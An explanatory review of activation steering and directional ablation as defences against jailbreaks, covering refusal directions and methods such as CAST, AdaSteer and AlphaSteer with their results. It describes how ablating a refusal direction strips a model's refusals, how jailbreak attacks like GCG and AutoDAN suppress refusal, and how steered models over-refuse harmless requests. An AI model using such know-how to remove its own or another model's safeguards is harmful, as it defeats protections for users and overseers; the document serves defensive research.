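# Activation steering and ablation as jailbreak defences, and whether they transfer across languages and encodings

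## How is refusal represented inside a language model?

Activation steering and directional ablation change a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Steering adds a vector to the numbers that the model computes internally, and ablation removes one. Both can act on refusal, the trained habit of turning down harmful requests, so they are candidate defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually build these defences from plain English prompts, but a user can write the same request in a language with little training text, in a cipher or in an encoding. Some researchers therefore study whether the defences still work on such inputs. Most experiments use open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whose internals anyone can read and change.

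### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a model of that size it holds about four thousand numbers.

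Each layer makes two changes. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its second part, a small feed-forward network usually abbreviated MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

activation after layer l = activation after layer l − 1 + attention update + MLP update

This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum for every later layer to use, unless a later update cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so only the activations at the end of a prompt can draw on all of it.

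A chat model's prompt ends slightly after the user's text, because the chat template adds a few special tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. These tokens have no content of their own, but they matter a good deal for refusal.

### Estimating a direction

An activation of four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the working assumption behind all of these methods is that some properties of a text correspond to directions: the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the text has the property. The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect one set of prompts with the property and one without it, record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, average each set and subtract:

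r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Subject matter, length and grammar vary within both sets and should roughly average out, leaving the systematic differences between them. But the harmful prompts often come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, and datasets differ in style as well as in harm, so the subtraction mixes the two differences.

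Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens therefore has 160 candidates, many of them useless. Most later work follows the procedure that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested each one on another 32 of each kind. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and removing it barely changed the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found so close to the output might only block particular words, such as the "I" that opens many refusals.

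The best token position differs from model to model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Let r̂ be the vector r scaled to length one, and let x be an activation. The component of x along r̂ is the dot product x · r̂, a single number for how far x lies in that direction. Activation steering adds a multiple α of the direction:

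x′ = x + α r̂

Directional ablation subtracts the component:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In two dimensions, if the direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the activation is x = (5, 0), then the component of x along r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose component along r̂ is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Adding 2r̂ to x instead gives (6.2, 1.6), whose component along r̂ is 5. Both operations change only the activation's component along r̂.

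The experimenter chooses the strength α. Arditi and colleagues added the vector r at its full length, which moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. In an earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they instead set the activation's component along r to its average value on harmful prompts, regardless of its previous value. If that average were 7 in the example above, x would become (7.4, 3.2).

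Ablation has no strength to tune, since it always sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. That component may not be zero on ordinary harmless prompts, so ablation can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation. That model is unusual in being a recurrent network rather than a transformer, but the objection applies to any architecture.

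### The single-direction result

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might be a by-product of reading the prompt and have no influence on the answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each model. If the direction controls refusal, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

They ran these tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The removal test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories from fraud to malware. The addition test used harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Both predictions held across the 13 models. The induced refusals can be elaborate. When asked under addition why gamification is important in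 education, Gemma 7B replied that gamification "is not appropriate for educational purposes" and could be harmful.

Most of the ablated models scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Scores did fall on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues added r at all token positions but only at the layer from which they had taken it, whereas they ablated it at every layer and token position. The residual stream plausibly explains this difference, at least in outline. A vector added at layer 12 stays in the sum and so affects all later layers. But a later attention or MLP update can easily restore a component removed at layer 12, because the rest of the activation still contains the information from which the model computed it. According to the forum post, the method aims to erase the direction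 from the output of every component that writes to the stream, so that the model can never represent it. Arditi and colleagues do not report results for ablation at a single layer, so this explanation is inferred from the architecture rather than measured.

Later work fills part of this gap. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) removes the direction only at the input of one well-chosen layer. If that is layer 12, counting from zero, the removal acts on the combined output of 25 earlier components, which are the embedding and two updates from each of the 12 layers before. It cannot remove what later layers add. *Centered Ablation* (2026) ablates only at the last layer. On Gemma-2-9B, a corrected form of last-layer ablation removed the opening words of refusal, but 116 of 240 continuations still went on to deflect the request, and the attack success rate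 stayed near 14%. The paper's explanation is that refusal in this model has a second stage, which no single direction carries.

One can also build the ablation into the model's weights, so that no component writes along the refusal direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which applies ablation to models that reason at length before they answer, treats this as mathematically equivalent to ablating activations but as a different threat. Changing activations requires control over the running model, whereas edited weights persist in every copy. Anyone who holds the weights can remove refusal again, so steering defences protect a model only when the defender runs it.

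Arditi and colleagues did not know how the model computes the direction from a harmful text or how the direction produces a refusal, and they did not expect the result to hold for all future models. They also made no claim about what the direction means. In their forum post, they called "refusal direction" a convenient name for something that might equally represent harm or danger, or nothing a person could interpret. Others have since argued over the number of directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes that one is enough. For defences, what the direction means has proved at least as important as how many there are.

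### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, either its activations did not mark the request as harmful, or they did and the model still failed to refuse. These two failures need different fixes, and researchers cannot distinguish them using an estimate that mixes harm with refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, set out to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in three models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They started from the observation that the models refused fewer harmful instructions without the special tokens that the chat template normally puts after a request. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. Because the instructions had not changed, some of the processing that produces refusal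 seemed to happen at the template tokens.

This suggested comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. At each position they averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones, which gave two cluster centres. They then checked which centre was closer to the harmful instructions the models had wrongly accepted and the harmless ones they had wrongly refused. At the end of the instruction, these cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, with the accepted harmful instructions closer to the harmful centre and the refused harmless ones closer to the harmless centre. At the end of the template the pattern reversed, and the accepted harmful instructions lay with the accepted harmless ones.

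They computed two directions from these centres by difference in means, a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions at its best layer caused refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer caused them 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction on Llama 2 and Qwen2. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). By comparison, refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

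Because the harmfulness and refusal directions have the same visible effect in these results, Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish them. They appended a question to each instruction asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A harmless instruction should therefore get "No", which looks like a refusal, and a harmful one should get "Certainly", which looks like consent. On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

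These results suggest that the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, and that the reply follows from the classification. A vector that simply pushed the model towards words of refusal could not produce refusals on ordinary prompts and "Certainly" on these prompts. The refusal direction looks more like a push towards the words themselves.

The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and note that larger models may differ. In a single-author preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found the two directions nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model, with a cosine of 0.16. But the steering test meant to confirm the difference held on Qwen and did not reproduce on Llama. *The Geometry of Harmfulness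 in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds weak similarity between the two directions, in attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and describes them as partially distinct. The geometric evidence is fairly consistent, but there is less causal evidence.

One reason a model might represent harmfulness and refusal separately is that it can only determine its reply after processing the request, and the template tokens come in between. Another is that it learns what counts as harmful from pretraining text, whereas refusal comes mostly from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Reblitz-Richardson could follow this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage. By the end of pretraining, directions for moral content reached a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretraining form, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The finished model's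 refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. Ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while performance on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The starting rate of 25% is low, so the ablation had less to remove than in a model that refuses nearly everything harmful.

An attack can work at either stage. Zhao and colleagues scored successful jailbreaks on the harmfulness and refusal directions and found that adversarial suffixes and prompting templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal was still high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well. Over-refusal shows the reverse pattern, in which the model refuses even though the harmfulness signal is generally low. For example, Llama 3 refused a harmless request to explain how to "sever" one's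 employment with a company.

If the harm signal often survives when refusal fails, it can serve as a detector. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. On persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75% and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%. On prompting templates against the same model, Latent Guard detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 91.4%. Further training on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance made the models answer harmful requests but barely changed their harmfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can fail on kinds of text unlike those used to build it.

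### One name, several estimates

The term "refusal direction" covers several things, so it is worth checking how each paper computed it. Arditi and colleagues subtract activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does the same, with 450 prompts of each kind. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* and Reblitz-Richardson instead subtract activations on prompts the model did not refuse from activations on prompts it did. Zhao and colleagues compute two directions from much the same prompts, differing mainly in token position. They point out that earlier papers often took a direction from the end of the template and assumed that it encoded harmfulness. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) gives one of the more careful descriptions, calling its estimate a refusal-linked contrast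 between harmful and benign prompts rather than a pure harmfulness axis.

For a well-trained model on plain English prompts, "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus accepted" give similar estimates, because the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and answers nearly every harmless one. The estimates differ when jailbreaks or unfamiliar input forms lead the model to answer harmful requests. The first contrast then still measures harm, with refusal mixed in to an unknown degree, while the second may no longer measure harm at all.

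### What counts as a successful defence

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that yield a harmful answer. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and it suits requests that have been translated but not otherwise disguised. Harmless refusal, also called over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Refusal selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. General ability is how well the model does ordinary work with the defence switched on, usually measured by accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics).

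No single one of these is enough, as some idealised cases show. The table assumes that a scorer detects refusals by their wording.

| What the model does | Attack success rate | Harmless refusal | Refusal selectivity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests only | 0% | 0% | 100 points | kept |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points | unusable |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 points | kept |
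| Produces nonsense | 0% | 0% | 0 points | lost |
| Refuses harmful requests, answers the rest badly | 0% | 0% | 100 points | reduced |

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect attack score, and so does a model that steering has broken. The broken model also passes the check for refusals of harmless requests, because its nonsense output contains no apology. Measuring selectivity detects both problems but not the damage in the last row, which only a test of ability reveals.

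Something close to the second row happens in practice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes to four open models, first as plain text and then with the letters swapped for look-alike characters, inside a template that introduced the text as encoded. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 82 points. With the characters swapped, it refused 99% of both, a selectivity of zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful swapped requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so it still distinguished between them fairly well. A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank Llama as safer than Qwen.

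Scoring is another source of error. Researchers detect refusals either by searching for stock phrases or by asking another model to judge the reply. Arditi and colleagues used a phrase list to detect refusals and the classifier Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content, and the two sometimes disagreed. This can happen when a reply deflects, as some do in *Centered Ablation*, because it contains no refusal phrase but still gives the attacker nothing. Model judges also make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues ran a yes-or-no jailbreak judge on replies to plain harmless requests, it flagged 61 to 70% of them as jailbreaks, so they dropped attack success rates from their results and reported only refusals. Attack success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare. A change within one paper, measured by one judge on the same prompts, is usually more reliable.

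## How does adding a refusal direction block harmful requests?

The simplest steering defence adds the same refusal vector r to the activations of every request, at a strength α fixed in advance. A successful jailbreak leaves the activations in a region where the model answers, so the defender sets α high enough to move them into the region where the model refuses.

### Why a fixed push raises refusal on every input

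Adding a refusal direction moves an ordinary question exactly as far towards refusal as a jailbreak. A small push could stop jailbreaks and leave ordinary questions alone if the jailbreaks started much closer to refusal, but many start further away. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions of prompts along a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero was the average position of plain harmful requests that the model answered, and higher values were closer to refusal. Prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves disguises with a genetic algorithm, averaged −75. Everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark averaged −51, and questions from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, averaged −41. If refusal starts at roughly the same position for all of them, any push that makes the model refuse the average AutoDAN prompt also makes it refuse the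 average everyday instruction.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to seven open chat models and tested them on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. All seven models refused more of the harmful requests, but they also refused more of the harmless ones. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from at most 5% to between 81% and 99% on six models and to 46% on the seventh.

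*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested adding a fixed refusal direction against seven types of jailbreak attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The addition blocked every attack on Llama and Qwen and 99% of them on Gemma. On Llama, it also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 8% to 96%, and the model refused to summarise the plot of a television series.

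Qwen's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, by contrast, rose only to 28%, but its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. The judge, GPT-4o, counted any direct attempt at an XSTest question as compliance, even if the answer was wrong, so the refusal rate would not have reflected most of the damage. For the jailbreaks, the judge had only two labels, rejection and jailbreak, so garbled replies could account for some of the perfect attack score.

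Refining the vector helps only partly. Sheng and colleagues also tested Surgical, which subtracts the part of the vector linked to mistaken refusals but still steers every request. With this method, 17% of attacks on Llama still succeeded, and the refusal rate for harmless requests rose to 38%. The alternative is to make the steering depend on the request.

### CAST: steering behind a gate

Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering, or CAST, which adds the refusal vector only when a test on the prompt's activations comes out positive:

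x′ = x + g α v

Here v is the refusal vector, and g, the gate, is 1 if the test is positive and 0 otherwise.

The method needs two vectors. To build the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues paired each of 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 of a compliant reply. They recorded the activations over those openings and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations varied most. Since both kinds of opening follow the same harmless instructions, the vector should capture refusal rather than harmfulness.

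To find the condition vector c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random, harmless everyday instruction for comparison. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and applied PCA again.

The test measures how closely an activation x aligns with c. It first projects x onto c, which keeps only the part of x that lies along c, and then takes the cosine similarity between x and that projection:

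s = cos(x, projection of x onto c) = |x · ĉ| / |x|

where ĉ is c scaled to length one. If x = (3, 4) and ĉ = (0, 1), the projection is (0, 4) and s = 4/5 = 0.8. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that compresses large values.) Then they compare s with a threshold θ.

A search over the training prompts sets the threshold θ, the layer to test, and whether the gate opens above or below θ. The search maximises F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a gate that opens when s is below 0.048. The test runs once, on the prompt. If the gate opens, the model generates every token of its reply with the refusal vector added. Otherwise, the reply gets no protection.

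The table gives the share of harmful and then of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | No steering | Fixed addition | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% / 0% | 100% / 96% | 91% / 2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46% / 1% | 77% / 46% | 70% / 2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53% / 5% | 93% / 90% | 86% / 6% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 36% / 0% | 99% / 95% | 88% / 7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19% / 1% | 98% / 92% | 83% / 2% |
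| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% / 3% | 84% / 81% | 87% / 3% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26% / 2% | 99% / 99% | 83% / 3% |

With the gate, refusal selectivity on Hermes 2 Pro was 81 points, compared with 18 without steering and 6 with fixed addition. But on six of the seven models, CAST's refusal rate for harmful requests was 7 to 16 points lower than fixed addition's.

However, Lee and colleagues tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and these requests closely resembled the training data. They generated the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench, which also supplied the harmful test prompts, and took both sets of harmless prompts from Alpaca.

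Others have tested CAST against attacks, with mixed results. Sheng and colleagues found that with CAST, attacks still succeeded 19% of the time on Llama, 33% on Qwen and 27% on Gemma. Zhao, Guo and colleagues used a partly different set of attacks on the same three models and found rates of 37%, 58% and 66%. They argue that CAST's gate learns to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks resemble harmless ones.

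The gate can also open for harmless prompts. CAST scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks that Sheng and colleagues used, on all three models. In their plot of s for Llama, most of the maths problems fall on the harmful side of the threshold. The procedure doesn't prevent this, because the search chooses a threshold that separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and maths problems resemble neither.

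The gate is also sensitive to its settings. Lee and colleagues report workable thresholds between 0 and 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 on Zephyr. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which re-tested CAST on toxic text instead of jailbreaks, reports a threshold of 0.006 for Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that the gate opens below the threshold on Qwen 2.5 1.5B but above it on Qwen 2.5 7B. Even after the search, F1 reached only 70 to 73%, and the gate often prevented steering altogether. Since the threshold matters this much, *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the collateral damage from such interventions, searches from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It also gives fixed addition and CAST the same refusal vector and strength, so that any difference between them comes from the gate.

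### AdaSteer: a strength for each request

A gate is either open or shut, but some jailbreaks need a harder push than others. AdaSteer computes two strengths for each request, one for a vector towards refusal and one for a vector towards compliance:

x′ = x + α_r v_r + α_c v_c

Zhao, Guo and colleagues estimated both the refusal and harmfulness directions by difference in means, choosing prompts that would separate the two. For the refusal direction, they subtracted the average activation on harmful requests the model answered from the average on harmful requests it refused. All of these requests are harmful, so the difference should reflect refusal. For the harmfulness direction, they used only requests the model answered, to exclude the effect of refusal, and subtracted the average for harmful ones from the average for harmless ones. The resulting direction points towards harmlessness,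 so harmful requests have low values on it.

AdaSteer uses the refusal direction itself as v_r and projects the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction to get v_c. As the formula is written, v_c is therefore a multiple of the refusal direction, so at any one layer AdaSteer only moves activations back and forth along a single line. The harmfulness direction affects how far they move.

The strengths come from the request's position along each direction. Let μ be the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered, and d a direction. The position is

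p = (x − μ) · d

and each strength is a straight-line function of it, α = w p + b, with separate values of w and b for refusal and compliance. To fit the refusal line, Zhao, Guo and colleagues took harmful requests that the model answered, increased the push until it refused and recorded the strength this took. The relation was almost linear, with requests further from refusal needing more. They fitted the compliance line in the same way, on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. They then adjusted both lines by a search on held-out data. The adjustment used a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts, so the method does see some jailbreaks in advance.

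The averages on Llama-3.1-8B show why the method needs both positions. The GCG attack appends an optimised string of characters to a request, and ReNeLLM disguises a request as a routine task such as editing a table. The two strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, so their values can be compared only within a column.

| Requests | Position towards refusal | Refusal strength | Position towards harmlessness | Compliance strength |
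|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| ReNeLLM | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| XSTest (harmless) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

On the refusal axis, the harmless requests fall between GCG and ReNeLLM prompts and receive about the same push towards refusal as GCG prompts. On the other axis, they fall on the opposite side of zero from every attack, so they receive a push towards compliance that offsets the push towards refusal.

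Removing the compliance vector confirms that it helps preserve normal responses to harmless requests. On Llama, the attack success rate stayed at 8%, but the refusal rate for harmless requests, averaged over XSTest and a similar benchmark called OKTest, rose from 2% to 26%. On Gemma, that refusal rate rose by only about three points, but the AlpacaEval score for ordinary replies fell from 48% to 33%. AlpacaEval measures quality as the share of replies that a judge prefers to those of the undefended model, so 50% means no loss.

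The full method cut the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 62% to 8% on Llama, from 59% to 8% on Qwen and from 70% to 14% on Gemma, although the separate undefended results for Llama average 55%, not 62%. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 6% to 2% on Llama and from 14% to 7% on Gemma, but rose from 5% to 9% on Qwen. AlpacaEval scores stayed between 48% and 50%.

On two of the three models, AdaSteer blocked more attacks and also reduced mistaken refusals, which is unusual for a defence. One reason may be that it can push an activation away from refusal as well as towards it, which neither fixed addition nor CAST does in these experiments. Zhao, Guo and colleagues also found that it worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they did not test larger models.

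### AlphaSteer: a map that vanishes on harmless requests

AdaSteer still computes a push for every harmless request and relies on the two parts cancelling. AlphaSteer aims for a push that is close to zero from the start. It replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix Δ, which turns the activation itself into a steering vector:

x′ = x + α Δx

Sheng and colleagues want Δx to be about zero when x comes from a harmless request and about equal to the refusal vector r when x comes from a harmful one.

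The first property comes from the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with every harmless activation is zero. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the harmless ones are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie on one line through the origin. The vector (1, −2) has dot product 2 − 2 = 0 with the first and 4 − 4 = 0 with the second. The null space therefore consists of all multiples of (1, −2), which form the line through the origin at right angles to the harmless one.

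Any activation splits into a part on the harmless line and a part in the null space. AlphaSteer discards the part on the harmless line before it computes the push. The activation (2, 1) lies entirely on that line, so its push is zero regardless of the rest of the matrix. The harmful activation (3, −1) equals (2, 1) + (1, −2), so discarding (2, 1) leaves (1, −2). If the refusal vector is r = (0, 3), AlphaSteer then needs a matrix that sends (1, −2) to (0, 3).

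Two more points show how this could go wrong. A new harmless request at (2, 0) is slightly off the line, so its null-space part is (0.4, −0.8) and it receives 40% of the refusal vector. A new jailbreak at (4, 1.5) is close to the line, so its null-space part is (0.2, −0.4) and it receives only 20%. The guarantee covers harmless activations that resemble those in the training data, and the steering is strong only for harmful activations that differ clearly from them.

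Real activations need an approximation. In 4,096 dimensions, the activations of 14,000 varied prompts may leave no direction completely unused. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank directions by how much of the harmless activations lies along them, and they treat the lowest 60% as the null space. Let P be the matrix that projects onto those directions. Then Δ = M P, and they choose M to minimise

‖M P H − R‖² + β ‖M P‖²

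where the columns of H are the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, R repeats r once for each of them, and the second term keeps the matrix small to limit overfitting. The solution needs no gradual training:

M = R Hᵀ Pᵀ (P H Hᵀ Pᵀ + β P Pᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The whole computation took 90 seconds for Llama, while training the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

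The next table compares AlphaSteer with the alternatives in the same tests. Harmless refusal is measured on XSTest and includes partial refusals, and GSM8K is accuracy on a sample of 100 problems.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate | Harmless refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 52% | 8% | 81% |
| fixed addition | 0% | 96% | 65% |
| CAST | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 9% | 84% |
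| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 79% | 3% | 96% |
| fixed addition | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| CAST | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 3% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 75% | 18% | 79% |
| fixed addition | 1% | 94% | 0% |
| CAST | 27% | 24% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 2% | 21% | 79% |

AlphaSteer blocked a few percentage points fewer attacks than fixed addition but preserved almost everything that fixed addition destroyed. It also held up fairly well when the attacker had access to the defended model. When GCG was optimised directly against each system, attacks on Llama succeeded 43% of the time without a defence, 21% with fixed addition and 5% with AlphaSteer.

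AlphaSteer's ability to spare harmless requests depends on its harmless data, as the two-dimensional example suggests. When Sheng and colleagues cut the harmless prompts from 14,000 to 3,000, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 9% to 42%. When they widened the null space from 60% of directions to 99%, the attack success rate fell to 1%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 84% to 33%. They also replaced the linear map with a small neural network, which blocked about as many attacks, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose to 36%, which they attribute to overfitting.

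The harmless data does not need to include every subject, however. Without any maths prompts in the training data, GSM8K accuracy was unchanged on Llama and fell by four points on Qwen and one on Gemma. Sheng and colleagues explain this with a measure of coverage, the share of an activation's squared length that lies within the main directions of the harmless training data. Coverage for maths problems was 0.97 with maths in the training data and 0.92 without it, so their activations still lay mostly within the main directions of data on other subjects.

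The AlphaSteer paper did not include AdaSteer among its baselines, so its results do not show which method works better. The two papers' attack results are also hard to combine, because undefended Qwen2.5-7B rejected 92% of prompts from one role-playing attack in the AdaSteer paper and 25% in the AlphaSteer paper, even though both papers used GPT-4o as judge and share three authors.

### Jailbreaks unlike the training data

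CAST fits a threshold to known prompts, AdaSteer a pair of lines and AlphaSteer a matrix. New jailbreaks may produce activations unlike those of any of these prompts, and the fitting doesn't determine what the defence does with them. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to earlier steering defences.

In one test, AlphaSteer was fitted to Mistral-7B-v0.2 with only some types of attack in the training data. StrongReject, a trained judge, scored the replies on how specific and harmful they were, so lower scores are safer. With GCG as the only attack in training, the score was 9% on GCG but averaged 32% on five other attacks. The score on PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, was 38%. Adding AutoDAN to the training data cut the score on AutoDAN from 36% to 2% and barely changed the others. All the scores were below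 9% only when the training data included all the attack types.

This is a serious weakness, but the defence still partly works on unseen attacks such as PAIR. Undefended Mistral scored 63% on PAIR, so AlphaSteer removed a good part of the harm.

Sheng and colleagues say that none of their seven test attacks appeared in training, yet they report attack success rates below 10%. The two papers use different models and scoring, but the training data probably explain much of the difference in results. Of Sheng and colleagues' 2,000 harmful training prompts, 1,000 came from a large jailbreak collection, which made the set much more varied than one attack type. They also showed that their training and test prompts shared little wording, but their own maths result shows that prompts with different wording can have similar activations. The two papers suggest that a steering defence generalises about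 as far as the variety of its training activations allows.

A defender cannot collect jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so Chen and colleagues simulate their effects inside the model. They add a vector at an early layer and measure how the activations shift at a later one. They search for vectors that cause large shifts in a consistent direction across prompts, with a penalty for vectors that resemble each other. The search uses no examples of jailbreaks. Applied to harmful requests that the model would refuse, many of these vectors produce harmful answers. Of 128 vectors, an average of 62 per prompt did so on Llama-3-8B, 75 on Qwen2.5-7B and 94 on Mistral. A simulated jailbroken activation is then

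x_sim = x_refused + m v

where v is one of these vectors and m is its size.

The defence itself is a small neural network f that assigns a single number, called a potential, to each activation. It works like height on a map, with refusal on high ground. Steering takes several small steps uphill:

x_(k+1) = x_k + η ∇f(x_k)

Here η is the step size and ∇f(x_k) is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest. Where f is flat, the gradient is zero and the activation doesn't change, so f should be flat around harmless activations and steep around jailbroken ones. The direction of the push can also vary from one activation to another, whereas AlphaSteer always pushes along the same refusal vector.

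Training alternates between an inner and an outer level. At the inner level, Chen and colleagues search for simulated jailbreaks where the gradient of f is close to zero, because the current defence barely moves those. At the outer level, they change f to make its gradient large there, while a heavy penalty keeps it close to zero around harmless activations. They trained on 500 everyday prompts, 500 borderline harmless ones and 1,000 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks.

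Chen and colleagues tested their defence on six types of attack. The average StrongReject score fell from 15% to 4% on Llama-3-8B, from 60% to 5% on Mistral and from 33% to 4% on Qwen. AlphaSteer scored 5%, 6% and 4% on the same models. Its Mistral figure is for the version trained on all six attack types. A defence built without jailbreak examples therefore did as well as one trained on the attack types tested. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as mostly below 5%, which is true of 10 of the 18 combinations of model and attack.

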